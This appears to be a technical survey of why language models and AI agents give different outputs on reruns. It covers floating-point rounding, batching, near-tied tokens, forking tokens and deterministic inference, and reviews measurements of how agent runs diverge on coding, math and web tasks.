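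The differences depend on batching and text length, so they are not random in the usual sense. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran each piece of text through a model alone twice, and then in a batch with others. The two solo runs agreed on every token in every valid test, so batching caused the changes in the third run. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave exactly the same statistics, which suggests that the software added the numbers in the same order for all three. For a small Qwen model, batching changed the gap between the top two scores at about 54% of positions when texts were 256 tokens long, but at none when they were 512 tokens long, so a test of only the longer texts would have missed the effect.

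It is unclear whether large or small batches cause more variation. Yuan and colleagues found somewhat more with small batches, while Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found more with large ones. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost no difference between batches of 2 and 64. If the software chooses a different method for each batch size, there may be no general trend.

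### When a rounding difference changes a token

Under greedy decoding, a small shift in the scores matters only if it changes which token comes first. Let *g* be the gap between the two highest scores, *z*₁ and *z*₂. At temperature 1, the formula for token probabilities gives

*g* = *z*₁ − *z*₂ = ln(*p*₁ / *p*₂)

If rounding can move each score by at most *q*, the gap between the top two scores can shrink by at most 2*q*, when the higher score falls and the lower one rises. Rounding can therefore change which token scores highest only if the leading token is ahead by 2*q* or less.

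Yuan and colleagues show two runs of a model on the same question that were identical up to one word. In the first run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so

*g* = ln(0.4975 / 0.4391) ≈ 0.125

In the second run, "have" had a probability of 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose "have". Relative to the third candidate, "need", the score of "have" barely changed, while the score of "know" fell by about 0.125. Consecutive BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If the scores were in that range, a single rounding step in one score was enough to change the word.

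Such changes occur only when the model's top two tokens are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on each text alone and in a batch of 32, then compared its preferred tokens at 32,640 positions. They used FP16, a 16-bit format more precise than BF16. The preferred token changed at 62 positions (0.19%), and the gap between the top two tokens had been below 0.05 at all of them. Only 4.3% of all positions had gaps that small.

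More precise arithmetic makes flips rarer. On a different chip, the same model had 320 flips in BF16 (about 1% of positions), 45 in FP16 and none in FP32. The smallest change the researchers observed in the gap was 0.0625 in BF16. It was 8 times smaller in FP16 and a further 8,192 times smaller in FP32, exactly as expected from the number of binary digits of precision in each format.

Fu and colleagues measured how much token probabilities varied between runs, whether or not a token changed. They ran ten exam questions 50 times in each setting, on four open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and four kinds of GPU, including one from Huawei. For roughly 90% of the recorded probabilities, the highest and lowest values across the 50 runs differed by less than 0.01%. The variation was much larger for tokens with probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8. The pattern was similar on every model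 and chip, and it held in a separate test of Gemma models with 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

Rounding shifts the scores of likely and unlikely tokens by similar amounts, but when the model converts scores into probabilities, the effect on a token's probability *p* is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). A shift of 0.1 in a token's score changes a probability of 50% by about 2.5 percentage points, but a probability of 99% by only 0.1 points. Fu and colleagues suggest that some models' output is less repeatable because they more often assign intermediate probabilities to tokens or write longer answers, not because their arithmetic is noisier. If so, recording the token probabilities from one run could give a rough estimate of how often reruns will differ.

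Yuan and colleagues also argue that these variations matter when a model samples its tokens at random. The variations do change the odds, but sampling already produces far more variation than a shift of a few points. Their own sampling results show how hard the extra effect is to detect. They ran each of a contest's 30 problems 16 times under each of six hardware settings. One model's average accuracy had a standard deviation across settings of 1.7 percentage points in BF16 and 1.2 in FP32. With that number of runs, random sampling alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 2.3 points. With 64 runs per problem, the spread was smaller in BF16 (0.4 points) than in FP32 (0.7).

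### Why long answers rarely stay identical

A flip at any one token is unlikely, but a long answer offers many chances for one. If each token has an independent probability *f* of flipping, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays identical is

(1 − *f*)ⁿ

With an illustrative *f* of 1 in 1,000, about 90% of 100-token answers stay identical, but only 61% of 500-token answers and 0.7% of 5,000-token answers do. The formula assumes that near-ties are independent, which they may not be, since some passages are more uncertain than others. It still fits at least one set of measurements well. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty counted 197 flips in about 30,000 tokens of answers to school arithmetic problems, a rate of 0.65%. For answers averaging 119 tokens, the formula predicts that 54% will differ somewhere between the solo and the batched run, and 53.8% did.

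Reasoning models, which often write thousands of tokens before answering, are therefore the most exposed. Yuan and colleagues tested two ordinary chat models and two reasoning models made by training smaller open models on the output of DeepSeek-R1. They used greedy decoding under 12 hardware settings, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 settings, in percentage points. AIME'24 is a set of 30 problems from a demanding American school mathematics contest.

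| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 9% variation in accuracy" is the first number in the table, so it is a standard deviation, not the difference between the best and worst settings. It is large in large part because the AIME test has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. The percentage of heads in 30 fair coin tosses has a standard deviation of 9.1 points, so that model's score under greedy decoding in BF16 was about as unstable as if each problem had depended on a coin toss. On the 500 problems of MATH500, gains and losses largely cancelled and the spread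 fell to about one point.

Individual answers were much less stable than the scores. In BF16, over 90% of the Qwen reasoning model's MATH500 answers diverged at some point between settings, often early, compared with only 2.2% in FP32. Across the BF16 settings, the length of this model's answer to an AIME problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens, which makes it hard to compare methods for shortening a model's reasoning. These results are for open models from 2024 and 2025 with at most 8 billion parameters, and the researchers did not test models above 70 billion.

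Running everything in FP32 removes most of the variation but roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues built LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in BF16 and converts each one to FP32 just before using it. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept the share of diverging answers below 3.4%. Other engineers have fixed the order of addition so that it no longer depends on the batch, though this slows the model somewhat. A third approach is to run the model in its fast mode and recompute only the tokens whose lead over the runner-up is small. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty put the share of tokens needing recomputation at 8% to 18.6% for the models they discuss.

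### Training a model to be more decisive

All these remedies cost something each time the model runs. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty asked whether training could produce fewer near-ties in the first place. They added a penalty to the usual training objective:

Loss = ordinary loss + λ · max(0, *m* − *g*)

*g* is again the gap between the two highest scores, *m* is the minimum gap the researchers want, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the gap is at least *m*. To choose *m*, the researchers measured how much rounding shifts the gap, found the size that these shifts exceed at only one position in a thousand, and doubled it.

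They tested the method on a half-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on school arithmetic. Compared with ordinary training on the same problems, the penalty reduced flips from 197 to 128, and the share of answers that differed between solo and batched runs from 53.8% to 38.1%. Accuracy also fell, from 35.9% to 33.1%. This is not surprising, because the penalty rewards a wide lead for the top token, whether or not it is correct. An earlier version tried to widen the correct token's lead instead, but it backfired because that token often started in third place or lower, and pushing it upwards created new near-ties.

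The remaining flips still occurred at a median gap of 0.125, the same as without the penalty, and the largest gap at which one occurred did not shrink. A system that recomputes doubtful tokens would therefore need about the same threshold as before. The benefits did not carry over to other kinds of text, and two of the first six models tested did not benefit as predicted. All the trained models had about half a billion parameters or fewer, so the results provide little evidence about the large models in commercial use.

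### Which tokens decide the answer

Most token changes don't affect the final answer. A model that writes "I have to find the area" instead of "I know that the area is" can still find the right area. A forking token is one where substituting a plausible alternative sharply changes the likely final answer. Rounding changes an answer mainly when the top candidates for such a token have nearly equal probabilities.

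Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, developed a way to find forking tokens by resampling. The model first writes one answer, called the base path. The researchers then return to each position in it and list the alternative tokens that had a probability of at least 5%. For each of these, and for the original token, they keep the text up to that point, insert the token, and let the model finish the answer 30 times. The final answers form an outcome distribution for that token. If *p*ₜ(*w*) is the probability of token *w* at position *t*, and *o*ₜ,*w* is the distribution of final answers after it, then the distribution for the position as a whole is

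*o*ₜ = Σ*w* *p*ₜ(*w*) · *o*ₜ,*w*

In the baker's problem, suppose the model is about to write how many rolls were left after the morning sale. It writes "16" with a probability of 90% and "32" with a probability of 10%. After "16", 95% of the completions end in the correct answer, 8, but after "32" only 20% do. Before the model writes the number, the chance of a correct answer is therefore 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 87.5%. The number is a forking token because replacing "16" with "32" lowers that chance from 95% to 20%.

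In 2024 the researchers applied this method to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, using 30 questions from each of seven tasks. In one question about actresses, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token. There the model named Mia Sara as the actress born on a certain date, and from then on nearly all completions gave her as the answer. In a physics question, the first digit of the result settled the outcome, and the model had a 54% chance of writing 9 and a 29% chance of writing 8. Some forks were in less obvious places. In one arithmetic problem, the likely answer depended on whether the model opened a bracket or wrote "by".

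A statistical test for sudden changes found at least one in 63% of questions about joining the last letters of names, 43% of questions from MMLU (a multiple-choice exam) and 27% of questions from GSM8K. It found none in a simple coin-flipping task. The researchers also estimated the chance that a randomly sampled answer would finish without taking any token that strongly changed the outcome distribution, where a strong change is equivalent to moving at least 42 percentage points from one answer to another. The average chance ranged from 13% for MMLU to 33% for a set of algebra problems. These estimates need some caution because the paper describes a chance that falls as the text gets longer, but its printed formula does not match that description.

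They concluded that language models are often "just a single token away" from a very different answer. This applies to sampling, which can pick a token that is much less likely than the top one. Rounding tends to change the choice only when the top scores are close. In the physics question, 9 led 8 by ln(54/29) ≈ 0.62, whereas half the flips that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty recorded in their arithmetic tests had gaps of 0.125 or less. Rounding would rarely turn that 9 into an 8, but sampling would pick the 8 in 29% of runs, and a rewording might shift the scores enough for greedy decoding to pick it every time.

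Newer work suggests that forks are also rarer than the first graphs implied. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on two open models with 8 billion parameters, one of them a reasoning model. They used 100 MMLU questions and collected 200 completions for each plausible token, and also collected 1,000 for two of the questions. With this many completions, the outcome distribution changed smoothly along most of the text and jumped only at a few forking points. Most of the apparent jumps in smaller samples were noise. When an answer's true share is 50%, an estimate from 30 completions has a standard error of 9 percentage points, so two neighbouring positions can easily seem to differ by 13 points when nothing has changed. With 200 completions, the standard error falls to 3.5 points. The measured noise was almost exactly inversely proportional to the square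 root of the number of completions, as expected if chance were its only source.

This does not undo the 2024 findings, because the statistical test used there was designed to separate real changes from noise, and the largest shifts were far too big to be due to chance. But a typical answer now seems to consist of long stretches where the choice of token hardly matters, separated by a few points where it matters a great deal.

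*Forking Fast* also reduces the computation the method needs, which matters because the whole study used 1.77 billion tokens. The researchers first locate the likely forks, then average the results from neighbouring positions between them. With 30 completions at every fourth token, this was as accurate as collecting about 3.3 times as many completions without averaging. The gain disappeared near the largest forks, and when the researchers sampled only every 16th token, they mostly missed the forks. All the questions were multiple choice with fairly short reasoning, so the method remains untested on long or open-ended work.

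### Are language models chaotic?

A small difference that grows until it changes the whole text resembles chaos, the property that makes weather hard to predict. In a chaotic system, two states that start almost in the same place move apart exponentially. If their initial distance is *d*(0), their distance after *t* steps is roughly

*d*(*t*) ≈ *d*(0) · e^(λ*t*)

λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent. If it is positive, even the smallest difference eventually becomes large. With λ = 0.1, for example, the difference doubles about every seven steps. The strict definition takes the limit as the starting difference shrinks to zero and the time grows to infinity, so that λ describes the system rather than one particular disturbance.

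Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, tried to measure this in a DeepSeek reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. They added tiny random changes to the long lists of numbers that represent the prompt's tokens inside the model, let the model write its answer with greedy decoding, and tracked the distance between its internal states in the changed and unchanged runs.

About 90% of the pairs of runs followed the same pattern. At first both runs produced identical tokens, and the distance between their internal states often shrank. Then the accumulated difference caused the runs to produce different tokens, and the distance soon jumped to its maximum. The researchers tried to fit an exponential curve to the distance, but the fit was generally poor. They concluded that discrete tokens prevent a robust estimate of λ, and instead used the divergence point, which is the number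 of tokens before the first difference.

The exponent means little here because it depends on where a near-tie happens to fall. Suppose the distance between two runs stays at 0.001 for 200 tokens and then jumps to 0.5 when a near-tie flips. The average growth rate is ln(500)/200, or about 0.03 per token. If the near-tie had come after 50 tokens, the rate would have been 0.12 with the same model. Starting with a smaller difference doesn't help either, since a difference too small to flip any token leaves the text unchanged.

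The FP32 results of Yuan and colleagues also count against exponential growth. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the typical disturbance from rounding was about 7,000 times smaller in FP32 than in BF16. If disturbances grew exponentially with λ = 0.1, the smaller disturbance in FP32 would delay divergence by only ln(7,000)/0.1, or about 90 tokens, and long reasoning traces would diverge nearly as often as in BF16. But Yuan and colleagues found that the share of diverging answers fell from over 90% in BF16 to 2.2% in FP32. We would expect such a drop if a rounding difference changed the output only when it was large enough to flip a near-tie between tokens.

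Jaca and colleagues do have evidence that disturbances can grow inside the model, both in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, and in the layers that process each token separately. Normalisation, which rescales the numbers between layers, counteracts this growth. A layer-by-layer analysis of a second model, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, gave similar results. When the researchers limited attention to an intermediate distance, the runs never diverged, because the altered prompt dropped out of reach before it had changed a token. This supports the view that attention carries a disturbance forward. But amplification within a layer is not enough to make the generated text chaotic, and "sensitive at near-ties" is a more accurate description. The analysis of whole answers covered only one small model.

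### Does deterministic inference solve the problem?

If rounding causes identical prompts to produce different answers, one solution is to make the arithmetic repeatable. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, argued that variation at temperature zero is a bug engineers should fix, and released software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of the batch. The same prompt then gives the same output every time. This helps engineers find faults, check that an update has not changed a system's behaviour, and carry out some kinds of training. It also helps research on robustness, because any difference between two prompts' outputs must then come from the prompts.

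But a model that always gives the same answer to one prompt may still answer a slightly different prompt differently. On a fully deterministic system, the model in the baker's example could always answer 8 to the original question and 16 to one of its paraphrases. In the paraphrase tests by Faghih and colleagues, GPT-4.1 lost 11.3% of its correct SimpleQA answers despite deterministic decoding. Deterministic inference can also hide fragility. If a near-tie decides whether an answer is right, reruns on an ordinary server may sometimes expose it, whereas a deterministic server will resolve the tie the same way every time.

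In FP32, each model that Yuan and colleagues tested got the same AIME score on all 12 hardware settings. But that score still comes from one path per problem, and a harmless change to the instructions could lead the model down other paths and change the score. Repeatable arithmetic lets other people reproduce the score, but it doesn't make the score a better estimate of the model's ability.

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, go further and argue that deterministic inference is harmful as a general rule. They distinguish three kinds of stability. Bitwise determinism means that every run produces exactly the same output. Distributional reproducibility means that repeated runs produce the same mix of outputs and the same success rate. Semantic stability means that the meaning or result stays the same even if the wording varies. In their view, a language model is a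 probability distribution over answers, and reducing it to a single answer hides its uncertainty, alternative lines of reasoning and rare but dangerous outputs. For example, if a model gives a harmful reply 1% of the time, greedy decoding may never show it, and 100 random samples have a 37% chance of missing it.

The researchers took four older language-understanding tasks and created paraphrased, slightly altered and deliberately confusing versions of the questions. They tested 17 models with greedy decoding, which produces one deterministic answer, and with voting, which takes the most common of ten randomly sampled answers. They divided average accuracy on the altered questions by accuracy on the originals. For Anthropic's Claude, this ratio was between 0.79 and 0.82 with greedy decoding and between 0.85 and 0.91 with voting, depending on the task. Nearly all the other models showed the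 same pattern.

This comparison sets one greedy answer against a vote of ten, so it does not isolate the effect of determinism. Voting improves results whenever the right answer is the most likely one. On a question with two options, a vote of ten with ties broken at random raises a model's accuracy from 70% to about 90%, but lowers it from 40% to about 27%. To show that random sampling itself makes answers more robust, the researchers would have needed to compare the greedy answer with a single randomly sampled one.

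The argument also conflates random sampling with uncontrolled rounding, although the paper distinguishes them at the start. Deterministic software does not require greedy decoding. A computer generates its random choices from a starting number called the seed, so if the arithmetic is repeatable, the same seed always gives the same sample. Researchers can therefore draw many different answers to a question and reproduce each one exactly. Joshi and colleagues accept that deterministic modes are indispensable for debugging and regression testing, and object mainly to making them the norm for deployment and evaluation.

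The two camps disagree less about evaluation than their papers' titles suggest. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan and colleagues recommend random sampling with several runs when resources allow, and ask researchers to report the average accuracy, the average length and error bars. They recommend FP32 for those who can manage only one greedy run.

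## How a small difference spreads through an agent's run

When a model answers a single question, a changed token affects only the text the model writes after it. In an agent, a changed token can also affect what happens outside the model. A different word in the reasoning may lead to a different search that returns a different document, which the model then reads at every later step.

Let *C*ₖ be everything in an agent's record at the start of step *k*. The model reads *C*ₖ and writes *G*ₖ, which contains its reasoning and its request for an action. The scaffold carries out the action and receives the result, *R*ₖ. The next step starts from

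*C*ₖ₊₁ = *C*ₖ ⊕ *G*ₖ ⊕ *R*ₖ

where ⊕ means joining one text to the end of another. A difference in *G*ₖ reaches the next step by two routes. The model's own words stay in the record, and the tool result changes too if the new words led to a different action.

Tools can shrink a difference as well as enlarge it. Suppose an airline agent finds a passenger's booking by name in one run and by booking number in another. If both searches return the same booking, the two runs continue from the same facts, though their records are worded differently. But if the passenger has two bookings and the search by name returns the older one, the agent reads the wrong fare rules, calculates the wrong refund and may make a payment that better reasoning at the next step won't reverse.

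### Measuring how far two runs part

Researchers use several measures of the distance between two runs, and each one ignores something.

| Measure | What it compares | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| First differing token | The position at which the two records first differ | Everything after that position |
| Cascade depth | How many steps in a row fail to match the original run after the two part | Whether those steps affect the result |
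| Step similarity | The wording of the reasoning at the same step number | That one run may simply be a step behind |
| Edit distance | The order of the actions | Details within an action |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | How often each kind of action occurs | The order of the actions |

The finest measure of the divergence point is the first token position at which the two runs differ. This is the smallest *k* for which *t*ₖ ≠ *u*ₖ, where *t*ₖ and *u*ₖ are the tokens at position *k* in the two runs.

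Zhang and Guo (2026), in *When Do LLM Agents Treat Surface Noise Differently from Semantic Noise?*, use cascade depth to measure how long a difference lasts. If the original run has steps A, B, C, D and E and the other run has A, X, Y, D and E, the cascade covers X and Y and ends at D, where the runs meet again. Two steps can match by having identical text or by sharing enough of their distinctive words. For step similarity, a program turns the reasoning at a given step of each run into a list of numbers, *a* and *b*, and computes the cosine similarity

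cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common.

Rabanser and colleagues used edit distance to compare the order of an agent's actions and Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare their mix. In an invented example, an agent handles the same refund request in two runs.

| Step | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
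| 1 | Look up booking | Check fare rules |
| 2 | Check fare rules | Look up booking |
| 3 | Calculate refund | Calculate refund |
| 4 | Ask customer to confirm | Check fare rules |
| 5 | Issue refund | Issue refund |

Turning the first run into the second takes three substitutions, at steps 1, 2 and 4. Using insertions or deletions would not reduce the number of edits. Dividing the number of edits by the length of the longer run gives an edit distance of 3/5 = 0.6. The order score is 1 minus this distance, or 0.4.

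For the Jensen-Shannon divergence, let *p* and *q* be the shares of each kind of action in the two runs, and let *m* be the average of *p* and *q*. The divergence is

JSD = ½ Σ *p* log₂(*p* / *m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q* / *m*)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two runs' action shares is 0 when the shares are equal and 1 when the runs have no kind of action in common. In this example, each action makes up 0.2 of the first run. In the second run, the fare check makes up 0.4 and the confirmation 0, so their averages across the two runs are 0.3 and 0.1. The other three actions have equal shares in both runs and contribute nothing. The sum for the first run is 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.3) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.083, and the sum for the second is 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.166. The divergence is the average of the two sums, about 0.125. Subtracting it from 1 gives a score of 0.875 for the mix of actions.

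The same pair of runs is therefore 87.5% consistent by one measure and 40% by the other. Neither measure reflects whether the customer received the right amount. Both count the missing confirmation like any other difference, even though it may break the airline's rules.

All of these measures compare two runs at a time, and two runs of an agent often differ even when nobody has changed anything. To separate the effect of a perturbation from this background, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, compare groups of runs. They score the similarity of every pair on a scale where identical runs get 1, and then calculate

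MMD² = (average similarity among original runs) + (average similarity among perturbed runs) − 2 × (average similarity between an original run and a perturbed one)

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. If all three average similarities are 0.7, the result is 0, because the perturbed runs resemble the original runs as much as the original runs resemble each other. If the average between the groups is 0.5 and the other two are still 0.7, the result is 0.4, and the perturbation has changed the agent's course. The original runs serve as a rerun control.

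### Where coding agents' runs part

The largest study of divergence, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. In each of the benchmark's 500 tasks, an agent must fix a reported problem in an open-source software project, and automated tests check the fix. The study combined three open models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on every task. Agents made an average of about 31 tool calls per run.

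The models were Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding) and Devstral-2, a 123-billion-parameter model from Mistral. One of the two scaffolds, nano-agent, was the researchers' own minimal design, so it could not have been in any model's training data. Both scaffolds kept the full record of each run. Many commercial agents instead summarise or drop older material, which might remove some differences between runs and create others.

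With nano-agent at the temperatures the models' developers recommend, runs of the same task diverged almost immediately. Among pairs of runs that diverged, the median first differing token was the fifth for DeepSWE-preview and the ninth for Qwen3-32B. At temperature zero (greedy decoding), these medians rose to the 56th and 32nd tokens. Devstral-2's runs also diverged later at temperature zero. Greedy decoding delayed divergence but didn't prevent it, because rounding still caused runs to differ.

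Bjarnason and colleagues also report the point where runs diverge as a percentage of the whole run. For DeepSWE-preview, the median is five tokens, which they put at 0.5%. If both figures were measured from the same place, the run would be only 1,000 tokens long, which is too short for dozens of tool calls. The token position seems to be measured from the end of the shared prompt, and the percentage perhaps from its beginning. Either way, the runs diverge near the start, usually before the agent has called any tool, so the first difference typically comes from the model or its hardware. Variable tool results may add differences later.

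One traced pair of runs shows how such a split can develop. Qwen3-32B, at temperature zero, had to add a method to the Paginator class in Django, a web framework. The two runs had identical reasoning for 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, whose path it had assumed, while the second searched the whole directory. Both found the right file, but the first run inserted the method in the wrong place and broke the program's syntax. The second read more of the surrounding code, found the right place and solved the task.

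One pair of runs cannot show that a small difference in phrasing grew into opposite outcomes, as Bjarnason and colleagues present it, although the order of events fits that account. The failed run made its fatal mistake well after the split, when both runs had already located the file. Failures were also common on any path, since the model solved only about 16% of tasks with this scaffold and setting. To test the account, one could take the record up to token 93, continue it many times with each phrase, and compare the success rates. If the agent succeeded equally often after either phrase, chance later in the run decided the outcome. Bigelow and colleagues ran this kind of test on single answers.

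The study also concludes that longer runs amplify variance. This is plausible, since each step can introduce a new difference or let a tool enlarge an old one. However, the experiment measured where runs diverge and didn't compare short tasks with long ones. A longer run also gives an agent more chances to notice a mistake, so the net effect of length is still unknown.

### Changing the words and changing the presentation

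Zhang and Guo used their framework, AgentDiff, to compare two groups of prompt changes that should not alter the right answer. One group replaces words that carry meaning, and the other changes how the question is presented. The edit distances below are shares of the text's characters, calculated in the same way as for actions.

| Change | Group | Average edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of the whole question | Wording | 0.480 |
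| Synonyms for some words | Wording | 0.257 |
| Words or clauses in another order | Presentation | 0.284 |
| Different spacing or capital letters | Presentation | 0.078 |
| Added irrelevant text | Presentation | 0.485 |

The study tested ten models, from Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters to DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The questions came from GSM8K, the competition problems of MATH, and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Each model worked in two scaffolds. In chain-of-thought, it writes out its reasoning in steps. In ReAct, it alternates reasoning with actions, so only the ReAct runs resemble those of an agent with tools. This made 60 combinations of model, benchmark and scaffold. Another eight tested other sources of rewordings, bringing the total to 68 combinations, with about 11,150 altered questions.

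For each combination, the researchers calculated

Δ = (share of answers that changed after a wording change) − (share that changed after a presentation change)

Chance variation between runs raises both shares, so it should largely cancel out in this difference. The average gap was 18.90 percentage points. Changing the spacing is a much milder edit than paraphrasing a whole question, so the researchers then sorted the altered questions into ten bins by edit distance and kept equal numbers from both groups in each bin. The gap rose slightly to 19.69 points and was positive in 64 of the 68 combinations. Matching by word overlap, similarity of meaning or change in length gave similar results, so differences in how much the questions changed, by these measures, don't explain the gap.

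The measure counts every changed answer, whether or not the first one was correct. A model that moves from one wrong answer to another counts as inconsistent, and small models get many competition math problems wrong. A gap of 19.69 points therefore doesn't mean that wording changes turn correct answers into wrong ones 19.69 points more often.

Another weakness is that a Qwen model with only 3 billion parameters wrote most of the rewordings, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was the main judge. Mistakes in meaning are much more likely in a paraphrase than in a change of spacing, so they would inflate the gap. Matching by edit distance cannot remove these mistakes, because replacing "half" with "part" hardly changes the text of the baker's question but leaves it without a definite answer. Some of Faghih and colleagues' GSM8K paraphrases also seem to have been faulty, even though they were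 checked more carefully.

The May 2026 version of the paper openly lists tests that went badly:

- Without the Qwen combinations, the average gap fell to 11.10 points. This implies an average of about 40 points for the 20 Qwen combinations, which belong to the same family as the model that wrote the questions.
- When a model from another family, Xiaomi's MiMo, judged a sample of the answers, the gap was positive in only 20 of 36 combinations, close to what a coin toss would give. The two judges agreed only moderately.
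- When MiMo wrote the rewordings for eight of the combinations, the ranking of those combinations by the size of their gap was almost unrelated to the original ranking. It stayed similar when a larger Qwen model wrote them.
- Neither the type of benchmark nor the model's accuracy reliably explained why some combinations had larger gaps, once the analysis allowed for the small number of models.

Zhang and Guo also tested a new model, Qwen2.5-14B, with 200 original questions per combination. Its average gap across chain-of-thought and ReAct was 0.84 points. On GSM8K with chain-of-thought, the gap was reversed, with 9.2% of answers changing after wording changes and 11.3% after presentation changes. They attribute the small gap to the model's ability, since a strong model changes few answers of any kind. They say the result replicates the direction of the gap but not its size, though support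 even for the direction is weak because the gap was positive in only four of six combinations.

To compare strong models with weak ones, the paper uses a set of 28 earlier combinations. In the figures printed for that set, the gap is positive in only 14 combinations and averages about 4.7 points, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's other result, a positive gap in 64 of 68 combinations. The 19.69 gap seems specific to one set of models, rewordings and judges, so a user of some other agent has little reason to expect a gap of that size.

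### How the reasoning drifts after a rewording

In runs of the 14-billion-parameter model, the first reasoning step stayed about as close to the original after wording changes as after presentation changes. From the second step on, wording changes caused more drift. They lowered similarity to the original reasoning by 0.056 more than presentation changes did at step 2, 0.093 more at step 3 and 0.088 more at step 4. Cascades were also 0.17 steps longer on average after wording changes, or about one extra step in every six runs.

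Zhang and Guo call this pattern "stealth divergence". They say that an agent given a reworded question tends to take the same first action as before, but its later reasoning goes wrong. A developer who checked only the first action would miss the problem. The similarity figures support the claim about later reasoning better than the claim about the first action. They show that the two groups of changes disturb the first step about equally, but both could be disturbing it a lot.

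The paper retracts two earlier claims about the mechanism because the new run did not support them. Previous versions reported that wording changes make an agent's run diverge from the original sooner, but in the new model they made it diverge 0.16 steps later. Previous versions also reported that agents correct themselves less often after wording changes than after presentation changes, but the new rates, 2.4% and 2.0% respectively, were too close to distinguish. The paper also withdraws a claim that the gap grows steadily with a model's accuracy.

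In the main set of models, cascades on GSM8K were 0.38 steps longer after wording changes (95% interval 0.02 to 0.87). MATH and HotpotQA showed no reliable difference, and the HotpotQA estimate was in the opposite direction. The GSM8K result also depended on how similar two steps had to be to count as a match. The difference grew to 0.66 steps when loose similarity was enough, and was no longer statistically significant when close similarity was required.

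### Forcing a different first action

In the studies so far, researchers changed either the prompt or nothing and waited for the runs to diverge. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, intervened more directly to create pairs of runs that differed in one controlled respect, so that they could compare the model's internal states. Their agent was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that carried out tasks on live websites, such as finding a particular used car. At each step, it received a description of the page and chose from a list of available actions.

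The researchers took runs in which the agent had chosen a valid action, removed that action from the list of options and ran the agent again. In 38% of cases, the agent invented an action that was not on the list, such as typing into a search box that the page didn't have. The table shows how the later steps compared with the original run. Page similarity is the number of distinct words that appear on both pages divided by the number that appear on either.

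| Step after the forced change | Same action as in the original run | Page similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.1% | 0.52 |
| 2 | 22.2% | 0.63 |
| 3 | 27.3% | 0.67 |

After one different action, the agent made the same next choice in only about 28% of pairs of runs, because the first action determined which page the agent saw, and the page determined what it could do next. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the two runs were no longer comparable after a single step.

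28% is a poor estimate of how badly small differences damage an agent's work. Removing the preferred action is a large intervention, since it may take away the best route to the goal. The researchers also report no control in which the agent repeated the task with an unchanged list. On live sites, where content changes between visits, some pairs of runs would have differed anyway. Comparing actions at the same step number also overstates the difference when one run is merely delayed. If the agent needed one extra click and then followed its old route, almost every later action would count as a mismatch, while the edit distance would record a single insertion.

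Page similarity rose from 0.52 to 0.67, which suggests that the runs may have drifted back together somewhat. However, pages on one website share menus and other standard text, and the set of pairs may have shrunk as runs finished. The test didn't record how often the altered runs still completed their tasks, so it measures only the change in path.

In another experiment in the same paper, the researchers disrupted the model's internal representation of the action list at steps where it had originally made a valid choice. In about half of those steps, the agent had already used the same page element earlier in the run and could recover its choice from the record of past actions. When the element appeared only in the list, the disruption changed the choice. The record can therefore preserve a good choice through a later disturbance, and presumably a bad one too.

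### Different paths to the same result

Runs that diverge within the first few dozen tokens often still reach the same outcome, good or bad. For Devstral-2 with nano-agent, estimates by Bjarnason and colleagues imply that about 49% of tasks would succeed in all of five attempts and about 24% in none, so nearly three quarters would end the same way every time. The first differing token is therefore a poor warning sign of failure, since it comes early in both successful and failed runs.

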